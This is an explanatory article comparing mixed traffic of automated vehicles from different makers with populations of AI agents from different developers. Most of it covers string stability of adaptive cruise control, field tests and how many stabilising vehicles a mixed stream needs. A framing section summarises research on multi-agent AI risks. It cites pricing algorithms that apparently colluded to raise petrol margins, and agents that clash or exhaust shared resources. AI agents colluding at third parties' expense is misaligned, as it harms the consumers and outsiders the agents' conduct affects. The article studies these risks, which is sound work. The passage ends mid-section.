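# What mixed fleets of automated vehicles show about AI agents from different developers

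## Automated vehicles from different makers and the question they raise for AI agents

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which a program does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Competing companies build these vehicles, each with its own program, and the vehicles share the road with one another and with human drivers. Engineers call this mixed traffic. They have studied on paper, in simulation and with real cars whether one car's braking spreads to the cars behind it, whether two cars that meet in a narrow street can settle who goes first, and whether drivers push in front of a car that always gives way.

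Anyone who has to judge a population of AI agents has a similar problem. Companies deploy programs that buy, book, write code and negotiate for their users, and these programs have begun to deal with programs from other companies. Nobody designed the population as a whole. Traffic is one of the few settings where competing products already form such a population and people have measured the result. It is unclear how far those measurements apply to AI agents, since language models are not physical machines governed by traffic rules.

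### From cruise control to robotaxis

A *driving policy* is the program, hand-written or learned, that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration. The most familiar kind is *adaptive cruise control* (ACC). The driver picks a speed and a gap, a radar or camera measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the program accelerates or brakes to hold the gap. Engineers usually state the gap as a *time gap*, the number of seconds the car takes to cover it. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a time gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres.

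*Cooperative adaptive cruise control* (CACC) adds radio communication to ACC. A CACC car can respond as soon as it receives a message that the vehicle ahead is braking, whereas an ACC car must wait until its own sensors detect the change. The faster response lets a CACC car follow more closely. A *platoon* is a line of vehicles that follow one another under automatic control and exchange messages.

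A *robotaxi* carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Besides keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, its driving policy has to choose lanes, predict what pedestrians will do and decide whether to go first at a junction. Makers train much of this behaviour on recorded driving.

The car-following part fits on one line. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, use a standard description called the optimal velocity model:

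acceleration = (V(s) − v) / τ + β × (v_lead − v)

Here v is the vehicle's own speed, v_lead the speed of the vehicle ahead and s the gap between them. V(s) is the driver's or program's target speed at that gap. It is zero up to a standstill distance s₀, then rises as (s − s₀)/T until it reaches the target speed for an empty road. T is the time gap, counted from the standstill distance. τ sets how slowly the vehicle moves towards its target speed, and β sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed between the two vehicles.

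As a hypothetical example, if s₀ = 5 metres, T = 1.5 seconds and the gap is 35 metres, the wanted speed is 20 metres per second. Two cars are travelling at that speed, each behind its own leader, when both leaders slow to 18 metres per second. The first term is still zero, so the braking depends only on β. A car with β = 0.5 brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and a car with β = 2 brakes four times as hard, even if the two cars are the same model and colour.

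### What can differ between two vehicles

Automated vehicles differ most visibly in their hardware. According to Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three*, Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and others add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A loaded truck also needs more distance to stop than a small car, whatever software it runs.

Then there is the control rule, meaning the formula and its settings, as with the two values of β.

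The last kind of difference is in learned habits and conventions. A *convention* is one of several workable ways to settle an encounter, and it works only if both sides follow it. For example, traffic can safely keep to the left or the right, as long as everyone keeps to the same side. Makers are most likely to miss this kind of difference because a clash of conventions appears only when two vehicles meet, whereas engineers can inspect hardware on a bench and estimate a control rule from recordings of one car.

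A car's brand is a poor guide to who developed its driving system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, builds a driving system and fits it to cars it buys from other companies. Its registered fleet in Texas consists of 874 Jaguars and 447 Ojai vans, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) describes a service due in Houston by mid-2027 in which Lucid builds the car, Nuro supplies the driving policy and Uber runs the ride network.

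Knowing that a vehicle is automated is also not much of a guide to how it drives. Zhao and Yu fitted the model above to recordings of 40 people driving round an 800-metre single-lane ring, and to three sets of recordings of ACC cars in real traffic. As groups, the people and the ACC cars differed on all five fitted numbers. Most ACC cars had a β below 1, while most people had a β above 1. Some ACC cars kept a standstill distance of 15 to 20 metres, while most people kept less than 5. But there was also wide variation within each group, with τ ranging from 5 to 20 in both. In one set of recordings, people and ACC cars had the same average, about 0.7, on a separate measure of how erratically a vehicle accelerates, while individual vehicles ranged from 0.6 to 1.0.

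Zhao and Yu conclude that two individual vehicles can differ by more than the two group averages do, and that sorting traffic into "automated" and "human" is therefore improper. The first claim is sound, but it would hold for almost any two overlapping groups. It does not mean that most of the variation lies among individuals. Zhao and Yu did not split the variation into within-group and between-group parts, and in their Ohio recordings the two groups separate fairly well on the erratic-driving measure. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the setting, since the people drove on a ring road and the ACC cars on ordinary roads.

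A simulation in the same paper is more useful to an assessor. Zhao and Yu held the *penetration rate*, the share of vehicles that are automated, at 50% and replaced one type of automated vehicle with two. Traffic at a given density then flowed at a wider range of rates. So how traffic behaves depends on the number of types of automated vehicle as well as their total share.

### Where the fleets meet

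Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). That month it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla's driverless operation is much smaller nationally. Its best week was 558,000 driverless miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the second quarter (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Driverless trucks also haul freight in Arizona and Texas.

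The fleets are most evenly matched in Texas, where the state register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos in mid-November 2026. Those figures overstate the number of cars in use, because a registered car may not carry passengers or even run. Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, relayed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), total only about 500 cars.

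By autumn 2026, robotaxis from three makers shared the streets of Austin. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) gives the dates. Waymo began paid service in March 2025 and now runs about 250 cars over 140 square miles. Zoox, which Amazon owns, brought its vehicles without steering wheels to downtown streets in March 2026. Tesla, which had carried passengers since summer 2025 with safety monitors in the car, opened its two-seat Cybercab to the public on September 4, 2026. Tesla reported 438,000 driverless miles in the city in the week to October 18. Waymo's latest figure was an average of about 406,000 a week for April to June.

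Cars from different companies have no way to negotiate with each other, and in October a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab blocked one another in a narrow street. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, gives a plausible reason to expect more such trouble: makers trained these vehicles to cope with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

Automated vehicles from different makers still meet each other much less often than they meet human drivers, but these encounters will increase faster than the fleets grow. Suppose vehicles mix at random and two makers each supply 1% of them. One pair in 5,000 will include one vehicle from each maker (2 × 0.01 × 0.01). If each maker's share grows to 5%, the proportion rises 25-fold, to one pair in 200.

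### Agents built on language models

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages with some independence. A company's purchasing agent might ask a supplier's sales agent for quotes, and the two agents might run on models from different developers. The developers may not have tested that pairing or know that it exists.

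*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why such meetings become common. Companies keep adopting AI, including in finance and military planning. Agents that act and adapt on their own have a competitive edge over systems that wait for a person. And agents meet more often as their number grows. In February 2025, when the paper appeared, groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, but they no longer are. Its main complaint, a more general form of Herger's about robotaxis, was that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will interact.

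They sort the failures by what the agents want and by whether outsiders want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same goal but fail to coordinate their actions. Strictly, the agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, which is rare among people. Hammond and colleagues argue that two automated vehicles on the same road come close, because both would lose far more in a crash than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

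*Conflict* covers agents whose goals differ but overlap. It includes any outcome for which some alternative would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Two cars that each try to go first and sit bumper to bumper for five minutes are in conflict, as are agents that exhaust a shared resource. In a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues cite, models managed common fisheries, pastures and pollution, and the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

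*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it comes at a third party's expense. After German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with the common good. An assessor who sees two agents fail to cooperate therefore needs to know which kind of failure it is before expecting the next model to fix it.

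Some failures fit none of the three classes. For example, a wave of braking can grow as it passes down a line of cars even though the drivers' goals don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of feedback "destabilising dynamics" and treat it separately, as one of seven risk factors.

The researchers also tested AI language models as drivers. They trained two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, on different driving conventions. One learned the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian practice of pulling to the left. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes (5%), while the pair trained on different conventions failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%).

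The experiment is valuable because it shows that each version did what it was trained to do, and that extra training made the pair perform worse. The experimenters chose conventions that contradict each other, and both models came from one developer, so the 77.5% is not an estimate of how often real agents would clash.

### Grades of evidence and the questions to ask

Evidence about mixed traffic comes from theory, simulation, test tracks and public roads, listed here from weakest to strongest for predicting what real vehicles will do. A proof gives an exact answer, but only about an assumed formula. Makers keep their actual control rules confidential, as Zhao and Yu note, so the formula is at best a close approximation. Simulation can cover thousands of vehicle mixtures, but the simulated drivers behave as the researcher programmed them. Test tracks have real brakes, delays and sensor errors,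 but few cars and staged events.

Evidence from public roads ranks highest, but observers there control almost nothing and often cannot tell whether a passing car is driving itself or in which mode. One filmed standoff proves that standoffs happen but not how often, and a careful track experiment may reveal more about the cause. For language-model agents, the equivalent of the public road is live use among other companies' agents. The emergency-vehicle experiment ranks far below that, with the simulations.

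An assessor does best to begin with the questions that engineers have already put to real vehicles, and to turn to agents with those answers in hand:

1. Does a small disturbance grow as it passes down a line of vehicles?
2. If it grows, how many stabilising vehicles would it take to damp it?
3. Can cooperative controllers from different makers work in one platoon?
4. When two driving policies meet and the rules do not settle the matter, who goes first, and do they ever deadlock?
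5. Do other road users take advantage of cautious vehicles?
6. Is a population safer with one shared program or with many different ones?
7. Do chains of language-model agents enlarge disturbances as lines of cars can?
8. What happens when agents from different developers meet?
9. Can competing developers agree on common rules and messages?
10. Which of the answers from traffic hold for AI agents, which fail, and which has nobody tested?

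## Measuring whether a line of vehicles enlarges a small disturbance

Suppose a car on a busy motorway slows by 5 km/h for a few seconds and then speeds up again. Each car behind it has to slow too. If each brakes slightly less hard than the one ahead, the dip in speed dies out as it passes down the line. If each brakes slightly harder, the dip grows until, far enough back, the traffic stops even though nothing is blocking the road. This travelling band of braking and accelerating is called a *stop-and-go wave*.

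A car's *gain* is the size of a disturbance after the car has reacted to it, divided by its size before. A line of cars has *string stability* if disturbances do not grow from one car to the next. Gains multiply along the line, so even a gain slightly above 1 matters. A car with a gain of 1.1 slows by 10% more than the car ahead, but 20 such cars in a row would turn a 5 km/h dip in speed into one of about 34 km/h.

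In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review of the research, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) distinguish string stability from *local stability*. A car is locally stable if it settles back to a steady gap and speed while the car ahead holds a constant speed. A locally stable car can still fail the test for string stability, which is harder to achieve. Korbmacher and colleagues think makers have not aimed for string stability, and say they tune ACC for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes it slow to respond.

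### Testing a car whose program is secret

An engineer can measure a car's gain without seeing its program. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports such measurements for seven 2018 model-year cars from two makes, based on more than 1,200 miles of driving.

First, a lead car went through known speed changes while the test car followed under ACC. The lead driver changed speed with the buttons of an ordinary cruise control. In some runs the leader held each speed for a minute before changing it by 5 mph, which showed what gap the follower keeps at each speed. In others it switched between 55 and 49 mph, or between 55 and 45, and held each speed for at least 30 seconds. In the harshest runs its speed dropped by 6, 10, 15 or 20 mph for only five seconds. GPS receivers in both cars recorded positions and speeds.

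The next step was to fit a car-following model to the recordings:

acceleration = k1 × (gap − s₀ − T × speed) + k2 × (speed of the car ahead − speed)

This is the optimal velocity model that Zhao and Yu used, written differently, with the same standstill gap s₀ and time gap T. The first bracket is the difference between the actual gap and the target gap, and k1, which equals 1/(τT), sets how strongly the car corrects it. k2 is their β, which sets how strongly the car reacts to a difference in speed.

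To fit the model, a computer simulates a follower behind the recorded leader and adjusts the model's parameters until the simulated speed is as close as possible to the measured speed. Gunter and colleagues fitted the model to each car using part of one run and tested it on the remaining recordings, where the speed error was typically between 0.1 and 0.8 metres per second. The largest error in any single test came from a hybrid that braked hard but accelerated gently. The model cannot match this behaviour well because it uses the same k2 for braking and accelerating. In the five-second dips, the hybrid's simulated gap was off by more than 9 metres.

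The engineer can use the fitted numbers to calculate the gain for any disturbance. Finally, the engineer puts several real cars in a line to check the calculation, because the fitted model only approximates the program.

### The condition for string stability

Take cars travelling steadily, and let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall slightly in a regular wave. Write x for the follower's departure from its steady gap, u for the departure of its speed from the steady speed, and w for the same departure in the car ahead. A dash marks a rate of change. Then

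x′ = w − u

u′ = k1·(x − T·u) + k2·(w − u)

Differentiating the second line and substituting the first removes the gap:

u″ + (k1·T + k2)·u′ + k1·u = k2·w′ + k1·w

The follower's speed settles into a wave with the same period as the leader's but a different size. Let ω be the frequency in radians per second, which is 2π divided by the period. Each differentiation multiplies the size of a wave by ω and shifts it by a quarter of a period. Terms a quarter-period apart combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so

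gain² = (k1² + k2²·ω²) / [(k1 − ω²)² + (k1·T + k2)²·ω²]

The gain is at most 1 when the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Subtracting the top from the bottom leaves

ω² × [ω² + k1·(k1·T² + 2·k2·T − 2)] ≥ 0

Fast waves have a large ω², so they satisfy this easily. For very slow waves ω² is close to zero, and the inequality then depends on the inner bracket. It holds for every wave only if

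k1·T² + 2·k2·T ≥ 2

This is the no-delay condition for string stability. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent condition in different notation. A longer time gap or a stronger reaction to speed differences makes the condition easier to meet. The standstill gap does not appear in it, so leaving 10 metres rather than 5 at a standstill makes no difference.

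With k1 = 0.2, k2 = 0.2 and T = 1.5 seconds, the left side is 0.2 × 2.25 + 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.05. This is well below 2, so the car is string unstable. It is still locally stable, because its errors shrink by almost two-thirds every four seconds when the leader holds a constant speed.

According to the gain formula, this car enlarges every wave with a period longer than about 14 seconds. The gain is highest, at about 1.12, for a wave of about 21 seconds. Ten such cars in a line enlarge that wave about 3.2 times, but they shrink a 10-second wave to about 1% of its original size. A test that uses only brief taps on the brake could therefore pass a car that enlarges slower disturbances.

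In the model, either of two changes would stop the car from enlarging a disturbance. The time gap could increase to about 2.3 seconds with k1 and k2 unchanged, or k2 could increase to about 0.52 with the gap still at 1.5 seconds. The longer gap takes up more road space, and the larger k2 makes the car react more sharply to every small change ahead, which passengers may dislike.

### What delay changes

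A real car needs time to measure the vehicle ahead and filter out sensor noise. Gunter and colleagues therefore let their seven cars react to the gap and to the leader's speed as they were a moment earlier. They left the car's own speed undelayed, since a car can measure that quickly. If the delay is d, the gain becomes

gain² = (k1² + k2²·ω²) / [(k1·cos ωd − ω²)² + ((k1·T + k2)·ω − k1·sin ωd)²]

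For very slow waves, this leads to a stricter requirement:

k1·T² + 2·k2·T − 2d·(k1·T + k2) ≥ 2

The delay lowers the left side, so a car that barely met the requirement without delay now fails it. Meeting the requirement is necessary for string stability but not sufficient, because with delay some higher-frequency waves may grow even when the lowest-frequency ones do not. An engineer therefore has to check the gain across all frequencies by computer.

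In the worked example, a delay of half a second lowers the left side from 1.05 to 0.55. The peak gain rises from 1.12 to about 1.34, at wave periods of 17 to 18 seconds. Ten cars then enlarge the wave by a factor of about 18 instead of 3.2. Real cars would reach their braking and speed limits before the wave grew that large, but the comparison shows how sensitive a line is to response time.

### Seven models, all unstable

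Gunter and colleagues found all seven models string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap the driver could select. Anyone can check this from their published fitted values. The table shows the results of using those values in the no-delay condition, which is more lenient than the condition with delay.

| Car | Shortest time gap (s) | Left side (needs 2) | Longest time gap (s) | Left side (needs 2) |
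|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-size sedan | 0.82 | 0.59 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| B, compact sedan | 0.73 | 0.30 | 2.02 | 0.56 |
| C, compact hybrid | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.99 | 0.67 |
| D, compact SUV | 0.54 | 0.32 | 1.85 | 0.89 |
| E, compact SUV | 1.13 | 0.44 | 1.79 | 0.68 |
| F, mid-size SUV | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| G, full-size SUV | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.76 | 0.60 |

No car reaches even half of the required value, and the fitted delays, from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, make the problem worse. The longer gap setting helps less than expected because all seven cars had a lower fitted k2 at that setting, so they reacted more weakly to speed differences.

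Cars that fail the same test can still differ greatly. When Gunter and colleagues simulated lines of identical cars behind a vehicle that briefly slowed by 6 mph, model F's ACC, at its short setting, cut out in any line of more than four vehicles. Model C's stayed on in lines of up to 15.

They then tested a real line of seven identical type A cars, all set to the shortest gap, behind a computer-controlled Ford travelling at 50 mph. The Ford slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, the speed at which its ACC switches off and hands control back to the driver. The 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, an average growth of about 23% per car. Korbmacher and colleagues give 19 mph in their review, but that is the increase from 6 to 25 mph. In the simulation of the same event, the last car stayed above 25 mph, so the fitted model had underestimated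 how much the dip would grow.

A "string unstable" line of cars may enlarge only some disturbances. In the other study, of a 2015 luxury electric car, Gunter and colleagues calculated the gain at each frequency. At the short setting, the car enlarged waves longer than about 18 seconds. The growth was greatest, about 15% per car, for waves of about 31 seconds. At the long setting, it enlarged only waves longer than about 53 seconds, and by less than 5% per car. In a simulated line at the long setting, a sudden dip shrank over the first 15 cars and began to grow again only after about 30. The fast part of the dip died out first while the slow part kept growing, so a short line can look stable when a longer one would not be.

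### Lines of cars from different makers

Gunter and colleagues' real line had seven copies of one car, so all of them enlarged waves of the same period most. In a line of different cars, the worst periods differ, but these differences cannot completely cancel the growth. The gain formula shows that, when there is no delay, every string-unstable car enlarges all waves slower than some limit of its own. In any mixture of such cars, a wave slower than all of their limits therefore grows at every car. The formula also implies that the order of the cars should not affect how much a wave has grown by the last car, because the total gain is the product of the individual gains, which is the same in any order.

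For *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Knoop, Wang and colleagues (2019) drove a line of seven cars of four makes (a Tesla, an Audi, two Mercedes and three BMWs) for 465 km on Dutch motorways on June 13, 2018. The cars controlled their own speed and steered themselves within the lane, while trained drivers supervised. All the followers used the shortest gap setting. The authorities let the line stay in the left lane and exceed the speed limit so that other traffic would break it up less often, but other drivers still cut in.

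When the Tesla at the front slowed from 100 to about 70 km/h, the last car slowed to about 40. The drop in speed had doubled from about 30 to about 60 km/h over six followers, growing by about 12% per car. Another time, a vehicle ahead of the line slowed to 80 km/h as it entered a tunnel, and the last car fell below 40, surprising the driver behind it. The worst situations occurred when the leader slowed, sped up and slowed again. Cars at the back were still accelerating to catch up while those at the front were already braking, and drivers had to step in to avoid a collision. Knoop and colleagues concluded that such cars should not drive in lines of more than three or four.

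They also put the recorded speeds of the first and last cars into a standard fuel formula. For the same 54 minutes of motorway driving, it gave 15.2 litres for the first car and 41.2 for the last. The formula is decades old and both figures are too high for modern cars, but the gap between them shows how much more the last car sped up and slowed down.

The trip is convincing evidence that a mixed line can be unstable in real traffic, but it is much less useful for comparing makes. About a quarter of the data was missing, the researchers could not always tell whether a car or its driver was controlling the speed, and cars of the same type mostly drove together. The Audi had the best records, and its ACC was in control 98% of the time.

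### How brand, order and gap setting matter

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, organised a more controlled test in October 2019 at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes the test, in which ten cars of seven brands were lined up behind a leader: three Teslas, two Audis, a BMW, a Jaguar, a Mazda, a Mercedes and a Toyota. The researchers compared the measured dips directly instead of fitting a model.

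On the first day the cars circled a nearly flat platform. A robot car led them at 30 or 40 km/h, braked to a lower speed and accelerated again. The researchers tested the cars in four orders with short, medium and long gap settings, and isolated 33 disturbances. They divided the drop in speed at each position in the line by the first follower's drop. At the short setting, the drop more than doubled by the end of the line. At the medium setting it stayed about the same, and at the long setting it shrank by almost half. The pattern was the same in every order, as expected from the formula.

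The long-gap result looks better than anything Gunter and colleagues measured, and the lower speed is a likely reason. At 30 km/h, the long setting could mean a time gap of more than 4 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds in the American tests at higher speeds. The same setting may therefore not make a line stable on a motorway.

On the second day the leader held a constant speed on a track with hills and bends, so the disturbances came from the road. At the end of a downhill stretch the first follower slowed to 26 km/h, and at the short gap setting the last car slowed to almost 10 km/h. Across 43 disturbances, the typical dip in speed grew along the line at every gap setting, but least at the long one. Switching one or two cars in the middle to the long gap helped slightly, mainly for the cars near them.

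For the flat platform, Ciuffo and colleagues combined the results of different cars at each position in the line. The combined results show that the mixture as a whole was unstable at the short setting, but they hide differences between brands, so they do not support the researchers' claim that the results do not depend on the make of car. Their car-by-car comparison suggests that brands did differ. The Toyota RAV4 did not enlarge disturbances on either track at any setting, while the Mercedes GLE and the Mazda 3 seemed responsible for most of the growth on the hilly track at the long setting. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that a car's place in the line may explain this, since they did not test each car separately or in every combination. For every car, though, a longer gap setting meant a lower gain. The electric cars did no better than the others, although the researchers had expected their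 motors' quick response to help.

An assessor therefore needs to know the gap setting first. A verdict on a car means little without the setting the driver chose, the speed and the type of road. Brand matters too, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

Fewer cars fit on the road when the gaps between them are long. At the short setting, the cars on the flat platform could sustain a flow of about 2,000 vehicles an hour in steady driving, about the same as human drivers. But after the leader slowed by 20 km/h, the flow was 407 vehicles an hour lower while the cars were speeding up again than while they were slowing down. The loss was 106 at the medium setting and only 4 at the long one. After a large disturbance, the short setting lost most of its advantage over the medium one. Ciuffo and colleagues want regulators to require string stability.

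Other Joint Research Centre tests had similar results. In a test at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden, five ACC cars from four makers enlarged disturbances in every condition. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, those cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, while Ciuffo and colleagues estimated 1 to 1.5 seconds for the cars in their study.

### Whether people drive any better

An unstable ACC makes traffic worse only if the driver it replaces would have done better, and people also cause stop-and-go waves. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove round a closed track. The drivers started evenly spaced with nothing in their way, and a traffic jam still formed. Gunter and colleagues warned in both papers that their results do not show ACC to be worse than human drivers. In their seven-car study, they added that ACC might enlarge disturbances more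 slowly than human drivers do.

Ciuffo and colleagues provide a partial comparison of ACC with human drivers. On the hilly track, they also had people drive the ten cars, and calculated how much more energy the followers needed at the wheels than the leader. Followers that keep speeding up and slowing down need more. With people driving, the followers needed 11% to 17% more on average, depending on the target speed. With ACC at the short setting, they needed 24% to 29% more. At the long setting, they needed 2% to 22% more, which was less than with people driving at two of the three speeds and more at the third.

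At the short setting ACC did worse than people, and at the long setting neither was clearly better. The people probably drove somewhat better than they normally would, because they knew they were in a test, had instructions to drive neither aggressively nor passively, and heard radio warnings about hazards ahead. Energy use is also only an indirect measure of whether a dip grows. A more recent paper, *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026), compares 25 real human-driven cars with a simulated line of ACC cars.

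### Watching two vehicles ahead

People have one advantage over a basic ACC: they often look past the car in front and start to slow before it does. Radio messages can give a program the same advance warning, but most cars cannot yet exchange them. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) studies a way to get this warning from radar alone. Radar waves can reach the second vehicle ahead by reflection, even when the first one hides it from view.

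Their program adds a second copy of the ACC formula, aimed at the vehicle two places ahead:

acceleration = k1 × (gap₁ − s₀ − T × speed) + k2 × (speed₁ − speed) + weight × [k1 × (gap₂ − s₀ − 2T × speed) + k2 × (speed₂ − speed)]

The numbers 1 and 2 mark the first and second vehicles ahead. The weight is 0 for ordinary ACC and 1 for a program that responds equally to both. A weight above 0 lets the car begin braking before the one in front has responded, which offsets some of the delay each car adds.

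Donà and colleagues took a typical ACC with k1 = 0.13, k2 = 0.4, a time gap of 1.75 seconds and a delay of 0.75 seconds. Even without the delay, the left side of the stability condition is 1.80, so this car is unstable. A weight of 0.5 made it stable. A designer could instead keep the original peak gain and cut the time gap by 40%, to about 1.05 seconds, to fit more cars on the road.

They then simulated lines of 14 cars following leaders whose movements had been recorded, with random settings for each following car. About 60% of the followers had to watch two vehicles ahead before the line stopped enlarging disturbances. That is a lot of cars, but the system works without any agreement between makers because each car uses only its own sensors.

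At least one maker already sells something like it. In a test at 110 km/h, Donà and colleagues found that a 2021 Tesla Model 3 began to brake for the second car ahead before the car between them had reacted. *Experimental Investigation of the Multianticipation Mechanism* (Donà, Mattas and Ciuffo, 2022), a separate study of a production car with this ability, measured an improvement in string stability of only about 10%. The shortest time to collision, meaning the seconds left before impact if both cars held their speeds, was twice as long. The maker seems to have tuned the system to avoid crashes rather than to calm traffic. Watching two vehicles ahead can restore string stability in theory and simulation, but this car did not show that on the road.

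### Whether newer cars still fail

The problem has been known since at least 2003, when a study quoted by Gunter and colleagues found that three ACC cars overshot when the car ahead changed speed. The evidence is strong for cars built up to about 2019, but there is much less for later ones.

Recent papers repeat the finding but rely mostly on older tests. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial ACC systems are not string stable, citing measurements largely from the tests described above. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting vehicle movements, says more cautiously that some production systems enlarge disturbances, and it also relies on earlier work. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) compares electric and combustion cars using a European collection of recordings that includes the 2019 Hungarian test.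 These papers don't show whether cars from model years 2024 to 2026 are string stable. Makers may have improved their software, so an assessor would have to repeat the test on those cars to find out.

A road test from November 2023 gives some reason to doubt that the problem has gone away. For *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues drove three cars with advanced driver assistance for about 3,000 km in Germany. One driver noticed that the car never settled to a constant speed, so the researchers changed their plan and had it follow a lead car that held its speed by cruise control. In 40 separate stretches, the following car's speed rose and fell by about 0.92 metres per second (3.3 km/h) either side of its average, once every 27 seconds.

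This is a failure of local stability, the easier of the two tests. The oscillation did little harm to the car itself, raising its estimated fuel use by only about 1%. But when the researchers put the car in the middle of the line, the car behind it did not damp the oscillation. They could not test longer lines on the road, so they simulated them. Adding the oscillation to the leader's speed increased a standard measure of acceleration and braking by 50% in a line of five vehicles and by 111% in a line of 20. The simulated cars reacted to every small change ahead, whereas real ones may ignore the smallest, so the true effect could be weaker. Still, at its short setting, the 2015 electric car that Gunter and colleagues tested would have enlarged a 27-second wave.

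## Working out how many stabilising vehicles a mixed stream needs

A line of cars can stay stable even when some of them enlarge waves, because the cars behind can shrink the waves again. A few cars that damp waves strongly can offset many that amplify them weakly. For example, nine cars that each enlarge a wave by 5% together make it 1.55 times as large. If a tenth car passes on only 60% of that, the wave ends up about 7% smaller than it began.

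### Averaging the gains

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Let G_A(ω) be the gain of an amplifying type of car for a wave of frequency ω, G_B(ω) the gain of a damping type, and p the share of damping cars. A long line does not enlarge the wave if the average logarithm of the gains is zero or less:

p × ln G_B(ω) + (1 − p) × ln G_A(ω) ≤ 0

Solving for p gives the share that this wave requires:

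p ≥ ln G_A(ω) / [ln G_A(ω) − ln G_B(ω)]

Each wave requires some share of stabilising vehicles, and the line needs the largest of these shares. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2026) uses the same condition for human drivers who all differ, but replaces ln G_A with the average of ln G across the drivers.

As an example, let type A be the unstable car from earlier, with k1 = 0.2, k2 = 0.2 and T = 1.5 seconds. Type B has the same k1 but reacts more strongly to speed differences (k2 = 0.6) and keeps a longer gap (T = 2 seconds). For type B, the left side of the no-delay condition is 3.2, well above the required 2.

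For very slow waves, the logarithm of a car's gain is close to ω² × (2 − left side) / (2 × k1). This is +2.375 ω² for type A and −3 ω² for type B, so keeping the slowest waves from growing requires a type B share of 2.375 / 5.375, or 44.2%. The full gain formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Wave period | Gain of A | Gain of B | Share of B needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long | just above 1 | just below 1 | 44.2% |
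| 60 s | 1.025 | 0.970 | 45.0% |
| 37 s | 1.062 | 0.931 | 45.6% |
| 21 s | 1.123 | 0.843 | 40.3% |
| 15 s | 1.028 | 0.765 | 9.5% |

The 37-second wave is the hardest to control and requires about 46% of the vehicles to be stabilising ones. Type A vehicles enlarge the 21-second wave more than the 37-second wave, but type B vehicles also damp it more.

Checking only the slowest waves causes little error in this example. A line of 100 cars with 45 of type B passes the slow-wave check and enlarges the 37-second wave by only 8% over its whole length. The error can be much more serious with a different damping car. If type B corrects its gap more weakly, with k1 = 0.05 instead of 0.2, the slowest waves require only 28% type B cars, while a 29-second wave requires 51%. A line of 100 cars with 30 of these weaker type B cars would pass the slow-wave check but enlarge the 29-second wave by a factor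 of about 36.

In 2009 the mathematician Jonathan Ward published a stability condition for mixed traffic that adds up the vehicles' effects on very slow waves, and many later papers used it. Montanino and Punzo (2021), in *On string stability of a mixed and heterogeneous traffic flow*, showed that a line of finite length can meet this condition and still be unstable, or fail it and be stable. They also objected that the condition gives only a yes or no, when a designer needs to know how far a line is from stability.

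Montanino and Punzo recommend looking at the frequency at which each unstable vehicle amplifies waves most, and they derive a test for instability from it. A line of vehicles can pass at those frequencies and still be unstable at another. In the example, 42% of type B is enough for the 21-second wave but not for the 37-second one. They also treat the cars' settings as random draws from a population, which gives a range of outcomes for a road instead of a single result. This suits real traffic better because nobody knows in advance which cars will be on the road.

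### When the order of the cars matters

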